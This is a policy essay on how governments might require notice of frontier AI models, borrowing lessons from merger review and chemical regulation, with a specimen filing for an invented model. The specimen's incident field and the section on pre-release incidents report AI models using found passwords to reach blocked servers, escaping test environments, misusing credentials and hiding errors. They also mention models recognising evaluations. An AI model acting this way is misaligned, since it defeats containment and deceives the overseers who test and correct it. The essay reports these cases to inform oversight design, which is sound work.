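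In February 2026, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the antitrust agencies not to let talent acquisitions escape review. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had already said that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used these deals to avoid review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). By March, the FTC's top antitrust official was saying that the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*.

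None of this shows that the companies broke the law. A buyer may want only the engineers, or may not want the start-up's debts and lawsuits. But these deals could matter for AI notification as well as antitrust. If a larger company hires a lab's researchers and licenses its models while the lab stays independent, a rule that adds up the revenue of affiliates won't combine the two companies' revenue.

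### Rules against avoidance devices

Under the FTC's Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any device that companies use to avoid a filing and apply the HSR Act to the substance of the deal. The rule is well drafted, but before 2026 it had produced only one civil penalty case, against Canon and Toshiba in 2019, according to Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026). Canon had bought Toshiba's medical business for $6.1 billion, and the two companies together paid $5 million in penalties, less than 0.1% of the price.

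The second case shows what the rule can do and how much it depends on luck. Edwards, a maker of heart valves, bought JC Medical from Genesis. The FTC alleged that instead of raising the stated price, Edwards made up the difference with a separate $25 million investment in Genesis. Edwards was also about to buy JC Medical's main competitor. According to the National Law Review, the FTC said Edwards understood that buying both would attract attention because they were the only two companies with devices of their type in American clinical trials.

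Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, according to Honigman's *The FTC’s Largest-Ever Penalty for HSR Act Violations*. Edwards must also notify the FTC before it buys any interest in another company that works on these devices. But the FTC found the side investment only because it was investigating a different deal, according to Stinson's *FTC Imposes Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Act Violation*. If Edwards had bought only JC Medical, the FTC might never have discovered the arrangement.

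HSF Kramer observes that past cases under the rule involved clear violations, so how the rule applies to Nvidia and Groq is untested.

An AI version of Rule 801.90 would be worth having, mainly because it would make lawyers cautious. It would be harder to enforce than the original because a training run that stops at 9.9×10^25 operations has more innocent explanations than a side payment of $25 million. Regulators would need emails or planning documents that mention the threshold, and they would have to know which company to ask for them. Requiring developers to keep compute records for any run above, say, half the threshold would help, and it would add very little work because they already track their compute.

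### Adding up the pieces

Aggregation rules are more dependable because they don't require anyone to prove a motive. HSR adds the shares a buyer already holds in a company to those it is about to acquire, so splitting one purchase into two doesn't avoid the threshold. But the rule applies to each target separately, so a buyer can still acquire many small companies in the same market, each below the threshold. The FTC has accused U.S. Anesthesia Partners and the private equity firm behind it of consolidating three large Texas markets this way, through 13 acquisitions.

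The AI laws likewise count later fine-tuning and affiliates' revenue toward their thresholds, but they don't combine separate models that a developer sells as one product. A rule that combined them would need a limit, since almost every AI service uses several small models for routine jobs. It could apply only where the models share one interface and the developer markets them as a single system.

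### Powers to call in small cases

A call-in power lets an agency review cases that fall outside the filing thresholds. US antitrust agencies legally have such a power already, because they can challenge an unreported merger at any time. The dialysis figures show that this power is of little use when an agency doesn't know a merger has happened.

In March 2021, as Wollmann notes, the European Commission began encouraging member states to refer mergers below their national thresholds to it for review. It used this approach to review the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests with no sales in Europe, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2022 and later fined Illumina €432 million for completing it during the review.

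In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states can't ask the European Commission to review a merger they have no power to review themselves. One of its main reasons was that companies must be able to tell in advance whether they need approval. The Commission withdrew its decisions on Illumina's purchase of Grail, including the fine, but Illumina had already spun Grail off.

Within weeks, the ruling led seven member states to withdraw their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Britain's competition authority, whose own law allowed it to look past the deal's form, treated the deal as a merger and cleared it the same month.

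The judgment still let countries refer small deals to the Commission if their own laws allowed them to call in such deals. Italy has such a law, and in October 2024 it referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages AI chips. The Commission cleared the deal in December, and Nvidia went to court to contest the referral. Call-in powers can therefore reach AI deals that the thresholds miss, without necessarily delaying them for long. But companies will fight the use of these powers, and an agency can defend it much more easily if a legislature has set out the power in advance, with criteria and a time limit.

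The Commission's power to designate AI models below the compute threshold meets that standard better than its old merger policy did, because the AI Act itself creates the power and lists the criteria for using it. But the Commission still has to find out that such a model exists, the same problem that arose with dialysis mergers.

### Short notices below the line

To address that problem, Wollmann proposes a simpler form for small mergers, which would give the agencies the basic facts at little cost to the companies. He points out that several states, including California, Oregon, New York and Illinois, already have notice programs for healthcare deals, but he reports no results from them. TSCA's low-volume exemption is an older example of a lighter filing for smaller cases. Another approach is to require notice of small deals only from companies with a record of avoidance, as orders like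 the one against Edwards do.

For AI, developers could submit a short notice for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It would contain little more than the developer's name, a compute estimate and the method behind it, whether the model was distilled from a larger one, and the planned release date. A regulator with a call-in power could then ask about the few models that look unusual. It would also see whether models were clustered just below 10^26, at 9.9×10^25, which outsiders can't see.

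A lower tier creates a new threshold, and some developers may try to stay under that one as well. They would gain much less from avoiding the short notice than the full one, since the form would take a few hours and wouldn't delay anything. A developer near 10^25 operations would also lose far more by training with less compute than by filing the form, but it might be able to get under the threshold just by counting operations differently. The short notice therefore needs the same counting rules as the full one.

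## What a filing should contain and when it should be due

For a model just under the threshold, a one-page notice is enough. Above the threshold an agency needs more, and the best way to work out how much more is to start with what officials might do after reading the filing. They have five main options:

- Do nothing. Officials need enough to see that the model is much like ones already in use: its compute, its test results, and how both compare with the developer's previous model.
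- Ask for more. They need to know how the developer got its results, what it didn't test, and whom to call.
- Test the model themselves. They need to know which results look worrying, what outside evaluators have already covered, and how many weeks are left.
- Warn others, such as banks or power companies. They need the hacking results, the release date and a list of who gets access first.
- Seek a restriction, where the law allows one. They need evidence that the danger is serious and the safeguards are weak, and they need to know whether the developer could withdraw the model later.

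Of the seven items that California requires from smaller developers, only the contact details and the release date help much with any of the five decisions. But officials don't need the developer's source code, training data or model weights for any of them, because they can test a model while it runs on the developer's own servers.

### A specimen filing

The table shows what a full filing might look like for an invented model, Heron 2.

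| Field | Specimen entry, filed July 11 |
|---|---|
| Identity and compute | Heron 2, a new model, not distilled from another. 1.06×10^26 operations, calculated from chip records: 9.6×10^25 in pretraining and 10^25 in reinforcement learning. |
| Capability tests | Solved 31% of a set of hacking tasks on the first attempt and 64% within 20 attempts. Heron 1 solved 12% and 30%. Testers spent 900 hours and used a version that doesn't refuse requests. |
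| Safeguards | Outside testers found two universal jailbreaks in 400 hours. The developer fixed both, and a 200-hour retest found no more. |
| Security of the weights | An outside assessor rated it at level 3 of 5 in May. |
| Release plan | Forty security companies get access on August 10 and the public on September 1. The developer will host the model and has no plan to publish the weights. |
| Internal use | Since April 20, 900 staff have used it to write code and run experiments. It works for up to six hours without supervision. Engineers review every change to the training code. |
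| Outside evaluators | A government institute had three weeks of access and a private firm, which the developer paid, had two. Both reports attached. |
| Known incidents | During a test in June, the model used a password it had found to reach a blocked server. |
| Certification | The head of safety signs that the filing omits no result that would change an official's view of the risk. |

The capability results need the most care, because a low score can come from a weak model or a weak test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain system on each independent attempt. A tester who lets the model try once will probably report a failure, but with 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

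An attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so the score over several attempts is closer to the real risk for hacking. The single-attempt score is more informative in biology, where someone may not learn for weeks that a procedure has failed.

The developer should also report which version of the model it tested. The version that customers get refuses dangerous requests, so a low score on it may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues also propose that developers report results on "evaluation awareness", meaning how well a model recognises that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

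Officials need the scores themselves because a company's assurance that its model stayed below a danger threshold depends on where the company set the threshold. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act, says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

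A rating of how secure the weights are is safer to file than a description of the defences. The research institute RAND has defined five security levels. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions about internal use and suggest starting with four: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond; how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones; what safeguards apply; and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

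ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, relies more on numbers that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that a person reviews. A company can satisfy such measures without careful review. An engineer who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, yet the company can report a review rate of 100%. ARI would therefore also have developers report whether supervisors' workload leaves them time for a real check, which is harder to audit but closer to what an official wants to know.

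### What the EU and federal lists lack

The EU's Model Report and the FRONTIER Act's transparency report are the obvious documents to compare with the specimen.

| Field | EU Model Report | FRONTIER Act transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and compute | Description of the model; compute goes in the earlier Article 52 notice | Basic description, no compute |
| Capability tests | Results and how testers obtained them | Results of assessments under the developer's framework, nothing on testers' effort |
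| Safeguards | Yes | Only as an "other step" under the framework |
| Security of the weights | Yes | No; the framework covers it in general terms |
| Release plan | Versions, and reasons for going ahead | Release date, uses and restrictions |
| Internal use | Yes | No; separate summaries, normally every three months |
| Outside evaluators | Their reports | How far the developer used them |
| Known incidents | Separate reports | Separate reports |
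| Certifying officer | No | No |

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a Model Report that contains most of what an official would want, including how a company uses the model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. Its main weakness is that companies can submit it on release day or later. It also leaves incidents to separate reports, so an official has to compare the documents to notice that a model about to be released was involved in an earlier incident.

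The U.S. House of Representatives bill has bigger gaps. A developer could comply by reporting that Heron 2 solved 31% of the hacking tasks, without mentioning the 64% or how long anyone spent on the test. The bill does require a machine-readable format, which would make filings easier to compare, but the format is of little use if each company chooses what to report.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of the federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. She says the blueprint's transparency requirement needs defined fields, an agreed level of detail, a schedule and a place to file. She also thinks Congress could put this requirement into practice sooner than the rest of the blueprint, because existing state and EU rules provide templates.

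Neither list requires a signature from the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead auditor signs the yearly audit, and the independent verifier certifies that its report is accurate and omits nothing material, but nobody at the company has to sign or certify the transparency report. ARI would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and requiring that officer to sign each filing would be a small step.

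### Four possible triggers

The earliest practical trigger is the start of training. Belfield suggests that developers might eventually have to report the model's expected capabilities, the security arrangements and the planned tests at that point. Since the most capable models take months to train, an agency would have plenty of warning. This is also the only trigger that comes before there are weights to steal. But the developer would have only predictions to report, and some training runs fail or change direction.

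First internal use comes later, when the developer has a working model and at least some test results, and the model starts to affect the company's own work. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely inside the company late in the model's development, after a 24-hour window for alignment testing. ARI's blueprint would treat such use as deployment.

External release is the easiest trigger to enforce because it is public. The last candidate, substantial modification, can't work alone, but it must accompany any of the others. Otherwise, a developer could file once and then change the model substantially without filing again.

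### Incidents before release

Events in 2026 suggest that notice tied to release comes too late for some risks. In July, OpenAI said that models had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, after the company accidentally connected them to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

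OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) covered the first pause in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the second. From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

Between the two pauses, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour under a voluntary scheme set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents involved unreleased models and included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online.

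A filing due a month before release would have come too late to warn anyone about these incidents, and an earlier filing might not have prevented them. An expert who read in advance how OpenAI contained its test models might have asked a question that exposed the problem, but OpenAI's own engineers knew far more and still missed it.

No agency could have responded in time either. Under the procedures Fortune described in August, OpenAI's monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. By November the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For accidents like these, containment and prompt incident reports matter more than advance notice.

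The better argument for early filing is that ordinary internal use can go on for months, which gives an agency time to ask about it. Charnock and colleagues point out that reports tied to releases can miss a model that does research or runs evaluations but never contributes directly to a product.

First internal use is also a convenient time to file. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. A filing due at the second stage could draw on work the company has already done. OpenAI would go further for its own records. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is a strong reason to write the document early but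 a weaker one to send every version to a government.

A law that uses this trigger has to define internal use, or developers will describe months of it as testing. Charnock and colleagues focus on "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core systems. A simple test for internal use would be whether the company keeps what the model produces, for example by adding its code to company systems or using its data in the next training run.

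One notice at the start of internal use will soon be out of date. Charnock and colleagues would require a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. ARI has a similar plan, modelled on the reports public companies file with the US securities regulator. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they have automated their AI research. By late October 2026 the defence press had covered the idea. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that it would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models.

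The four-day rule is the less certain part of ARI's plan because research automation tends to grow gradually. Two honest companies could disagree by months about when the change became material, whereas a company's accountants know when it has lost a major customer. The quarterly filing would cover most of these changes anyway.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights calls for the strictest rules, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new report, but the developer doesn't have to file it before release day. Developers should always have to submit the complete filing before they release weights.

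A filing for an open-weight model should also have different contents. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals with a little further training, so tests with the refusals in place show very little about how dangerous it could be. The developer should instead test a version that it has trained to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did this for biology and hacking before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, so the test is feasible, at least for a large company.

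Khan also points out that developers can't observe incidents once a model's weights are released, so a rule that relies on developers to report them leaves out open models almost entirely. The filing before release may be the last useful information the government gets from the developer.

The best objection to such a rule is that it would delay some open models while foreign developers published similar ones without filing anything. The filing should therefore compare the model with the most capable one already available for download. Officials would have little reason to intervene if Heron 2 were no better at hacking than that model, but a delay would be easier to defend if it were much better.

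### Frequent updates

A developer can reverse a small update to a hosted model within hours and may make dozens of them a year. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more precise criteria.

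This definition covers new tools fairly well but is less clear about further training that makes a model more capable without changing how customers use it. A developer might argue that the result is neither a new model nor a substantial modification. The EU's approach is broader. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or new integrations increase the risk.

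OpenAI asked in its June blueprint for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. Any such threshold should apply to the total change since the last full filing, not the change since the last version. Suppose the law requires a new filing when a model's hacking score rises by 5 points, and each monthly update adds 2. The third update brings the total rise to 6 points, so it requires a new filing. If officials compared each version only with the one before, no update would require a filing, even though the score would rise 24 points in a year.

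Test scores don't reflect every important change, so some changes should always require a filing, such as removing a major safeguard or publishing the weights. For other changes, a list of updates every three months would be enough.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

A developer has good reasons to keep parts of the specimen filing confidential, and they differ by field. The compute figure could help competitors work out how efficiently the company trains its models, though it becomes less useful to them over time. The release date is sensitive only until the company announces it. Disclosing the text of a jailbreak that still works could cause harm, though disclosing how many jailbreaks testers found would not. Details of internal use may reveal how the company does research.

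It would therefore be better for the form to specify which fields become public, and when, than to let each company choose what to redact. Heron 2's identity, main test results, outside evaluators and certifying officer could become public on release day, and the compute figure a year later. The agency would keep the security rating, working attacks and details of internal use confidential. ARI also separates information by subject. It would require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public.

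Confidential filing works only if the government can keep the filings secret. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data, but it warned the companies.

A similar break-in at an AI agency would be far worse if the agency held the models themselves. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models' weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The NSA is better at protecting secrets than most agencies, but a single system holding the weights of every leading American model would attract the world's best hackers. Testing on the developer's own servers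 avoids that risk, although the developer can then watch what the testers do.

Freedom-of-information requests are an easier problem, because a statute can exempt the filings. The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts only the reports of independent verifiers and their supporting material. Its section on transparency reports and internal-use summaries tells officials to limit access to some of these documents but does not exempt them. Existing law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and those protections would probably cover most of what developers send. But the danger of releasing a list of ways to defeat a safeguard has little to do with commerce, so Congress should extend the exemption to such lists.

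Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. Khan argues that the categories in OpenAI's blueprint, such as security and proprietary information, are broad enough to cover almost anything. A yearly audit wouldn't solve this, because it would check whether the company followed its own framework, not whether its redactions were fair. She would have companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and name someone to decide contested cases.

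The FRONTIER Act has a process like this, but only for verifiers' reports. If the Under Secretary, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the original in private. The same section allows redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary". The section on transparency reports has neither that limit nor the review, although the Under Secretary could add procedures by regulation. Adding both would take a few lines. The Under Secretary is an imperfect judge, since an official who failed to act on a worrying result may not want others to see it. State attorneys general can request a review, which gives some protection against that, but a right to appeal to a court would be better.

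### Filing in two stages

A law could require two filings instead of one, because a developer has little to report early in a model's development, and the government has little time to act if it is first notified on release day.

The first would be a short notice, due when internal use begins. It would contain the developer's name and a contact, the estimated compute, the tasks that staff are giving the model, the expected month of release, and whether the developer might publish the weights. The second would be the full filing, due a fixed number of days, say 30, before anyone outside the company can use the model for anything but testing. The number would depend on how fast the agency can work. If the developer still hadn't released the model 90 days after internal use began, the full filing would be due then, so a company couldn't avoid it by using its best model only internally.

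Heron 2's developer would send the short notice on April 20. The full filing would be due on July 11, which is 30 days before the first security companies get access and 52 days before the public does. An agency would have 16 weeks' warning before any outside use, though for the first 12 it would know only the basics.

The paperwork would be cheap for companies of this size. If a developer makes four major releases a year, and each pair of filings takes 300 hours beyond the work already in its system card, the filings would cost $240,000 a year at $200 an hour. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending minimum for large developers spends about $333 million a year on AI development, so the filings would add less than 0.1%. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the costs of their proposal, but they expect most of the work to be in setting up the process.

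Delay is the larger burden. Developers often adjust a model until shortly before release, so a filing made 30 days ahead describes a version that isn't quite final. If the law required the filing to describe the final version, it would add a month to every release. It would be better to accept a near-final version, then require a one-page update on release day that lists what has changed. If the final version scored much higher on a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to file the new results and wait again. This rule would occasionally penalize late improvements, and some developers would object to it.

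The first deadline is easier to evade because only the company knows when its staff began to rely on a model. Access logs would show the date, so the law should require the company to keep them and let the agency ask for them.

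## Incomplete and misleading filings

The developer of Heron 2 could fail to file properly in four ways. It could send nothing. It could file but leave out the June incident, in which the model used a password it had found. It could fill in every field but describe the model's hacking skills only as "within expected limits". Or it could state that outside testers found no jailbreaks when they had found two.

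A clerk or software can spot a blank field. Recognizing that a completed field contains no real information takes an expert, and proving that an answer is false usually takes a subpoena or a witness. Chemicals and merger regulators have long dealt with all three problems.

### Gaps in chemical dossiers

The most systematic evidence comes from Germany, where the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment checked REACH dossiers for the national environment agency. In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) screened 1,814 dossiers for substances that companies make or import at least 1,000 tonnes of a year. They used a decision tree for each subject, such as damage to genes or harm to aquatic life. They judged 58% of the dossiers non-compliant and one compliant, and left 42% unresolved.

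That result overstates the problem, because a dossier failed if it fell short on a single subject, and most of the failures involved only one or two. Many of the unresolved dossiers used data from a similar substance or gave a reason for skipping a test, and the screening didn't assess whether these choices were justified.

Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) examined those substitutes and excuses in a follow-up in *REACH Compliance*. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), also in *REACH Compliance*, then screened 2,053 dossiers for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes and examined a random 500 more closely.

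| | 1,000 tonnes or more, screening | 1,000 tonnes or more, after follow-up | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dossiers | 1,814 | The same 1,814 | 500 |
| What the percentages measure | Whole dossiers | Range across subjects | Average across eight subjects |
| Compliant | One dossier | 19–56% | 45% |
| Non-compliant | 58% | 12–61% | 24% |
| Unresolved | 42% | 12–61% | 31% |

The 24% in the last column is a share of subjects, not dossiers, so it doesn't show that smaller-volume dossiers were much better. At least 46% of those dossiers had a gap, since 46% fell short on aquatic toxicity alone.

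The German teams mostly checked formal requirements, such as whether a company had justified its use of substitute data, rather than whether the science was right. They warned that their method differs from the official compliance check by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Some dossiers that passed may therefore contain poor science, and some unresolved ones may be fine.

In 28% of the key studies that the 2017 team examined, the tested material didn't match the substance the company had registered. An AI developer can create the same mismatch, accidentally or deliberately, by testing one version of a model and releasing another.

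Companies also often relied on substitutes for testing. In the 100-to-1,000-tonne group, they had supplied a standard test of the substance itself for only 12% of the entries, and substitute data or a reason for not testing for 57%. The most common substitute was "read-across", the use of results from a related chemical. In the 2020 study, 61% of the read-across arguments met the formal criteria and 17% didn't. An AI developer does much the same when it argues that a new model is so similar to its last one that the old tests still apply. The argument may be correct, but a regulator needs to see the reasons for it.

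### How so many weak dossiers got through

*Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2020) puts much of the blame on the completeness check that ECHA ran in its early years. The check was purely technical, and dossiers with no meaningful information passed it. The first two registration deadlines, which covered the largest volumes and some of the most hazardous substances, fell in that period.

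In June 2016 ECHA added a manual check by its staff to stop companies from submitting "manifestly irrelevant data" in place of what the law requires (Sanchez Saez, 2015, *Updated completeness check*, ECHA presentation). Staff sent back 329 (20%) of the first 1,653 dossiers they checked, and about 95% of those passed on the second attempt (Teknoscienze, *REACH NEWS*), which suggests that most companies could provide better information when asked.

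ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) states that the manual check does not assess the quality of the information. ECHA's *Revised completeness check to be launched in April 2020* (2019) announced that the check would also cover the chemical safety report, but again only to see whether the required parts were there. For a hazardous substance, these include an assessment of how people or the environment might be exposed to it.

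ECHA assesses the quality of dossiers in later compliance checks, and it finds gaps nearly every time. It asked for more data after 168 of 183 checks in 2016, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017), and after 240 of 271 in 2020, according to CIRS's *2020 Compliance Check Results*. The dossiers it checks aren't a fair sample, because ECHA concentrates on substances it already has concerns about. The figures therefore don't show that nine in ten of all dossiers are deficient, or that four years of stricter screening achieved almost nothing.

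The effect of the higher checking target is just as hard to evaluate. When the European Commission (2019) proposed raising the minimum from 5% of dossiers to 20%, ECHA also undertook to screen every existing registration. According to EU Transition Pathways, ECHA's five-year report of June 2026 describes better dossiers. The report still lists data quality and late updates among the main problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026). No study seems to have separated the effect of more checks from that of the stricter entry test.

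The early leniency has been hard to undo. A company that got a registration number with an incomplete dossier keeps the number, even if a later update exposes the gaps. Führ and colleagues want ECHA to withdraw such numbers and argue that it already has the power to do so. An AI agency that started with a lenient check would have even less chance to repair the mistake, because many of the models would be obsolete before it rechecked their filings.

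### Complete notices with no test data

Because TSCA requires companies to submit only data they already have, many complete notices contain no safety tests. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. According to EPA figures from the same decade, about two-thirds of notices had no test data of any kind, and more than 95% had nothing on environmental effects. These numbers predate the 2016 amendments.

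Most of these companies weren't breaking the law. A toxicity test costs money and may reveal a hazard that the company would then have to report, so the law gives companies a reason not to test. Since 2016, EPA has had to restrict chemicals it knows too little about, which has weakened that incentive.

The state AI laws have a similar weakness, because a developer that assesses fewer risks has less to report. A fixed list of tests, like the one in REACH, would help, but toxicologists have had much longer to agree on their tests. Khan points out that there is no agreed method yet for measuring loss of control, AI's ability to speed up its own development, or even its hacking and biological skills.

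### Documents that executives wrote for themselves

Merger law avoids part of this problem by requiring companies to submit documents that already exist. Under Item 4(c) of the HSR form, they must hand over studies and reports that officers or directors wrote or received to evaluate the deal, if these discuss market shares, competitors or growth prospects. Item 4(d) adds sales memoranda, bankers' analyses and papers on expected savings.

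A company planning a merger has a strong incentive to tell the government that the deal won't affect competition. But its directors are about to spend a great deal of money, and they want to know whether the target is their main rival. Papers written for the directors are valuable to an investigator because the company has no use for papers that mislead them.

In January 2025, the Justice Department sued the private equity firm KKR over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. According to the complaint, *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), KKR left required documents out of its filings for at least ten deals, altered documents for at least eight, and didn't file at all for two. Some deals appear in more than one group.

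According to the complaint, one partner told a subordinate to revise a chart "for HSR purposes", and the subordinate then deleted material headed "Competitive Behavior". An employee asked to collect documents for another deal wrote that she had "always been told less is more", and a senior executive agreed.

The clearest example is KKR's $300 million bid for TalentNeuron, which analyses the labour market. KKR already owned TalentNeuron's main competitor. Its filing contained only two Item 4 documents, which caught the Antitrust Division's attention. When KKR refiled, it added a report on the benefits of combining the two companies. The investment committee had received that report on the day of the original filing, and a committee member had certified the filing as complete immediately afterwards. A subpoena later produced three more documents, and KKR abandoned the deal. It blamed the omissions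 partly on its outside lawyers.

The penalties were large because the waiting period doesn't start until both sides have made complete filings. If a document is missing, a company that closes the deal is in violation every day until it corrects the filing. By January 2025 the government counted more than 10,000 days of violations across the 16 deals. At the maximum rate at the time, $51,744 a day, that comes to more than $517 million.

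The government sought $650 million from KKR, according to Claims Journal (2026), and settled for $250 million in August 2026. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) notes that this was more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty. KKR disputes the government's description of its conduct, according to MLex's *KKR to pay record $250M fine to US DOJ* (2026), and the settlement means no court will decide who is right. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026), the public had 60 days to comment before the court could enter a final judgment.

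Penalties averaging $15.6 million per deal may well deter other firms, but obtaining them took a subpoena and years of investigation. The investigation into TalentNeuron began with an official who knew roughly how many documents a deal of that size should produce. An AI agency will need to have reviewed some filings before its staff can notice when documents appear to be missing.

### The longer merger form

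While it was pursuing KKR, the government also tried to require more information from merging companies. The FTC's new HSR form took effect in February 2025 and was the first major overhaul in more than 40 years, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). It required companies to describe in writing where they compete and to supply more internal documents, including some regular business reports unrelated to the deal.

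The FTC estimated that the new form would add an average of 68 hours to each filing, up from an old average of 37 hours. The added time would cost roughly $40,000 at the hourly rate the FTC assumed. National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026) describes the new burden as more than three times the old one, slightly above the 2.8 times these figures imply.

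The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's new merger filing form in February 2026. The judge found the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, and that the agency couldn't name one illegal merger the old form had missed, according to Mondaq's *Old HSR Form Returns as Fifth Circuit Rejects FTC's Bid* (2026). In March an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force while the FTC appealed. Companies went back to the old form, though the FTC still accepted the new one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* (2026).

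The judge's test is hard to meet because an agency rarely learns about the cases it missed. But the FTC could meet it by looking back at deals it let through and checking whether customers were worse off afterwards, much as Wollmann did by tracking dialysis patients' survival and hospital stays.

The KKR case does little to support the longer form, since the old form already required everything that KKR allegedly withheld. A company willing to hide its investment committee's report would probably not write candidly about competition either. For an AI agency, the ruling is a reason to have the statute specify the main contents of the filing, because an agency with a new form would have no past failures to cite if a court asked it to justify each question.

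### What AI developers have disclosed so far

Developers' public reports have had most of the same faults, though nearly all the examples date from before SB 53 took effect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled as experimental, and published the first model card for it, a short safety and performance report, about three weeks later. A notification law would have to specify whether an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as deployed.

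Many reports have also lacked detail. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded seven companies in its July 2025 AI Safety Index and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to publish, and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave them a low average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the researchers had changed the questions and added companies.

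The best parallel to the mismatched chemicals is Meta's launch of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta advertised a high ranking on a popular site where users compare chatbots, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking. The version people could download ranked far lower. Meta disclosed the difference in its announcement, so this wasn't a false statement, but a hurried official could easily have missed the disclosure.

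Enforcement has not yet clarified what counts as an incomplete or misleading filing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The EU can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. Neither provision appears to have led to a public penalty. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex remains an allegation, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California still needs to strengthen the system of evaluators and assessors who would check developers' claims.

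### Why an honest test result can be too low

Even a developer that reports every result accurately may understate what its model can do, because a failed test may mean only that the testers didn't find the right approach.

Part of the problem is statistical. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% on a hacking task would still fail 30 independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). Thirty straight failures therefore can't confidently rule out a rate that high, which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

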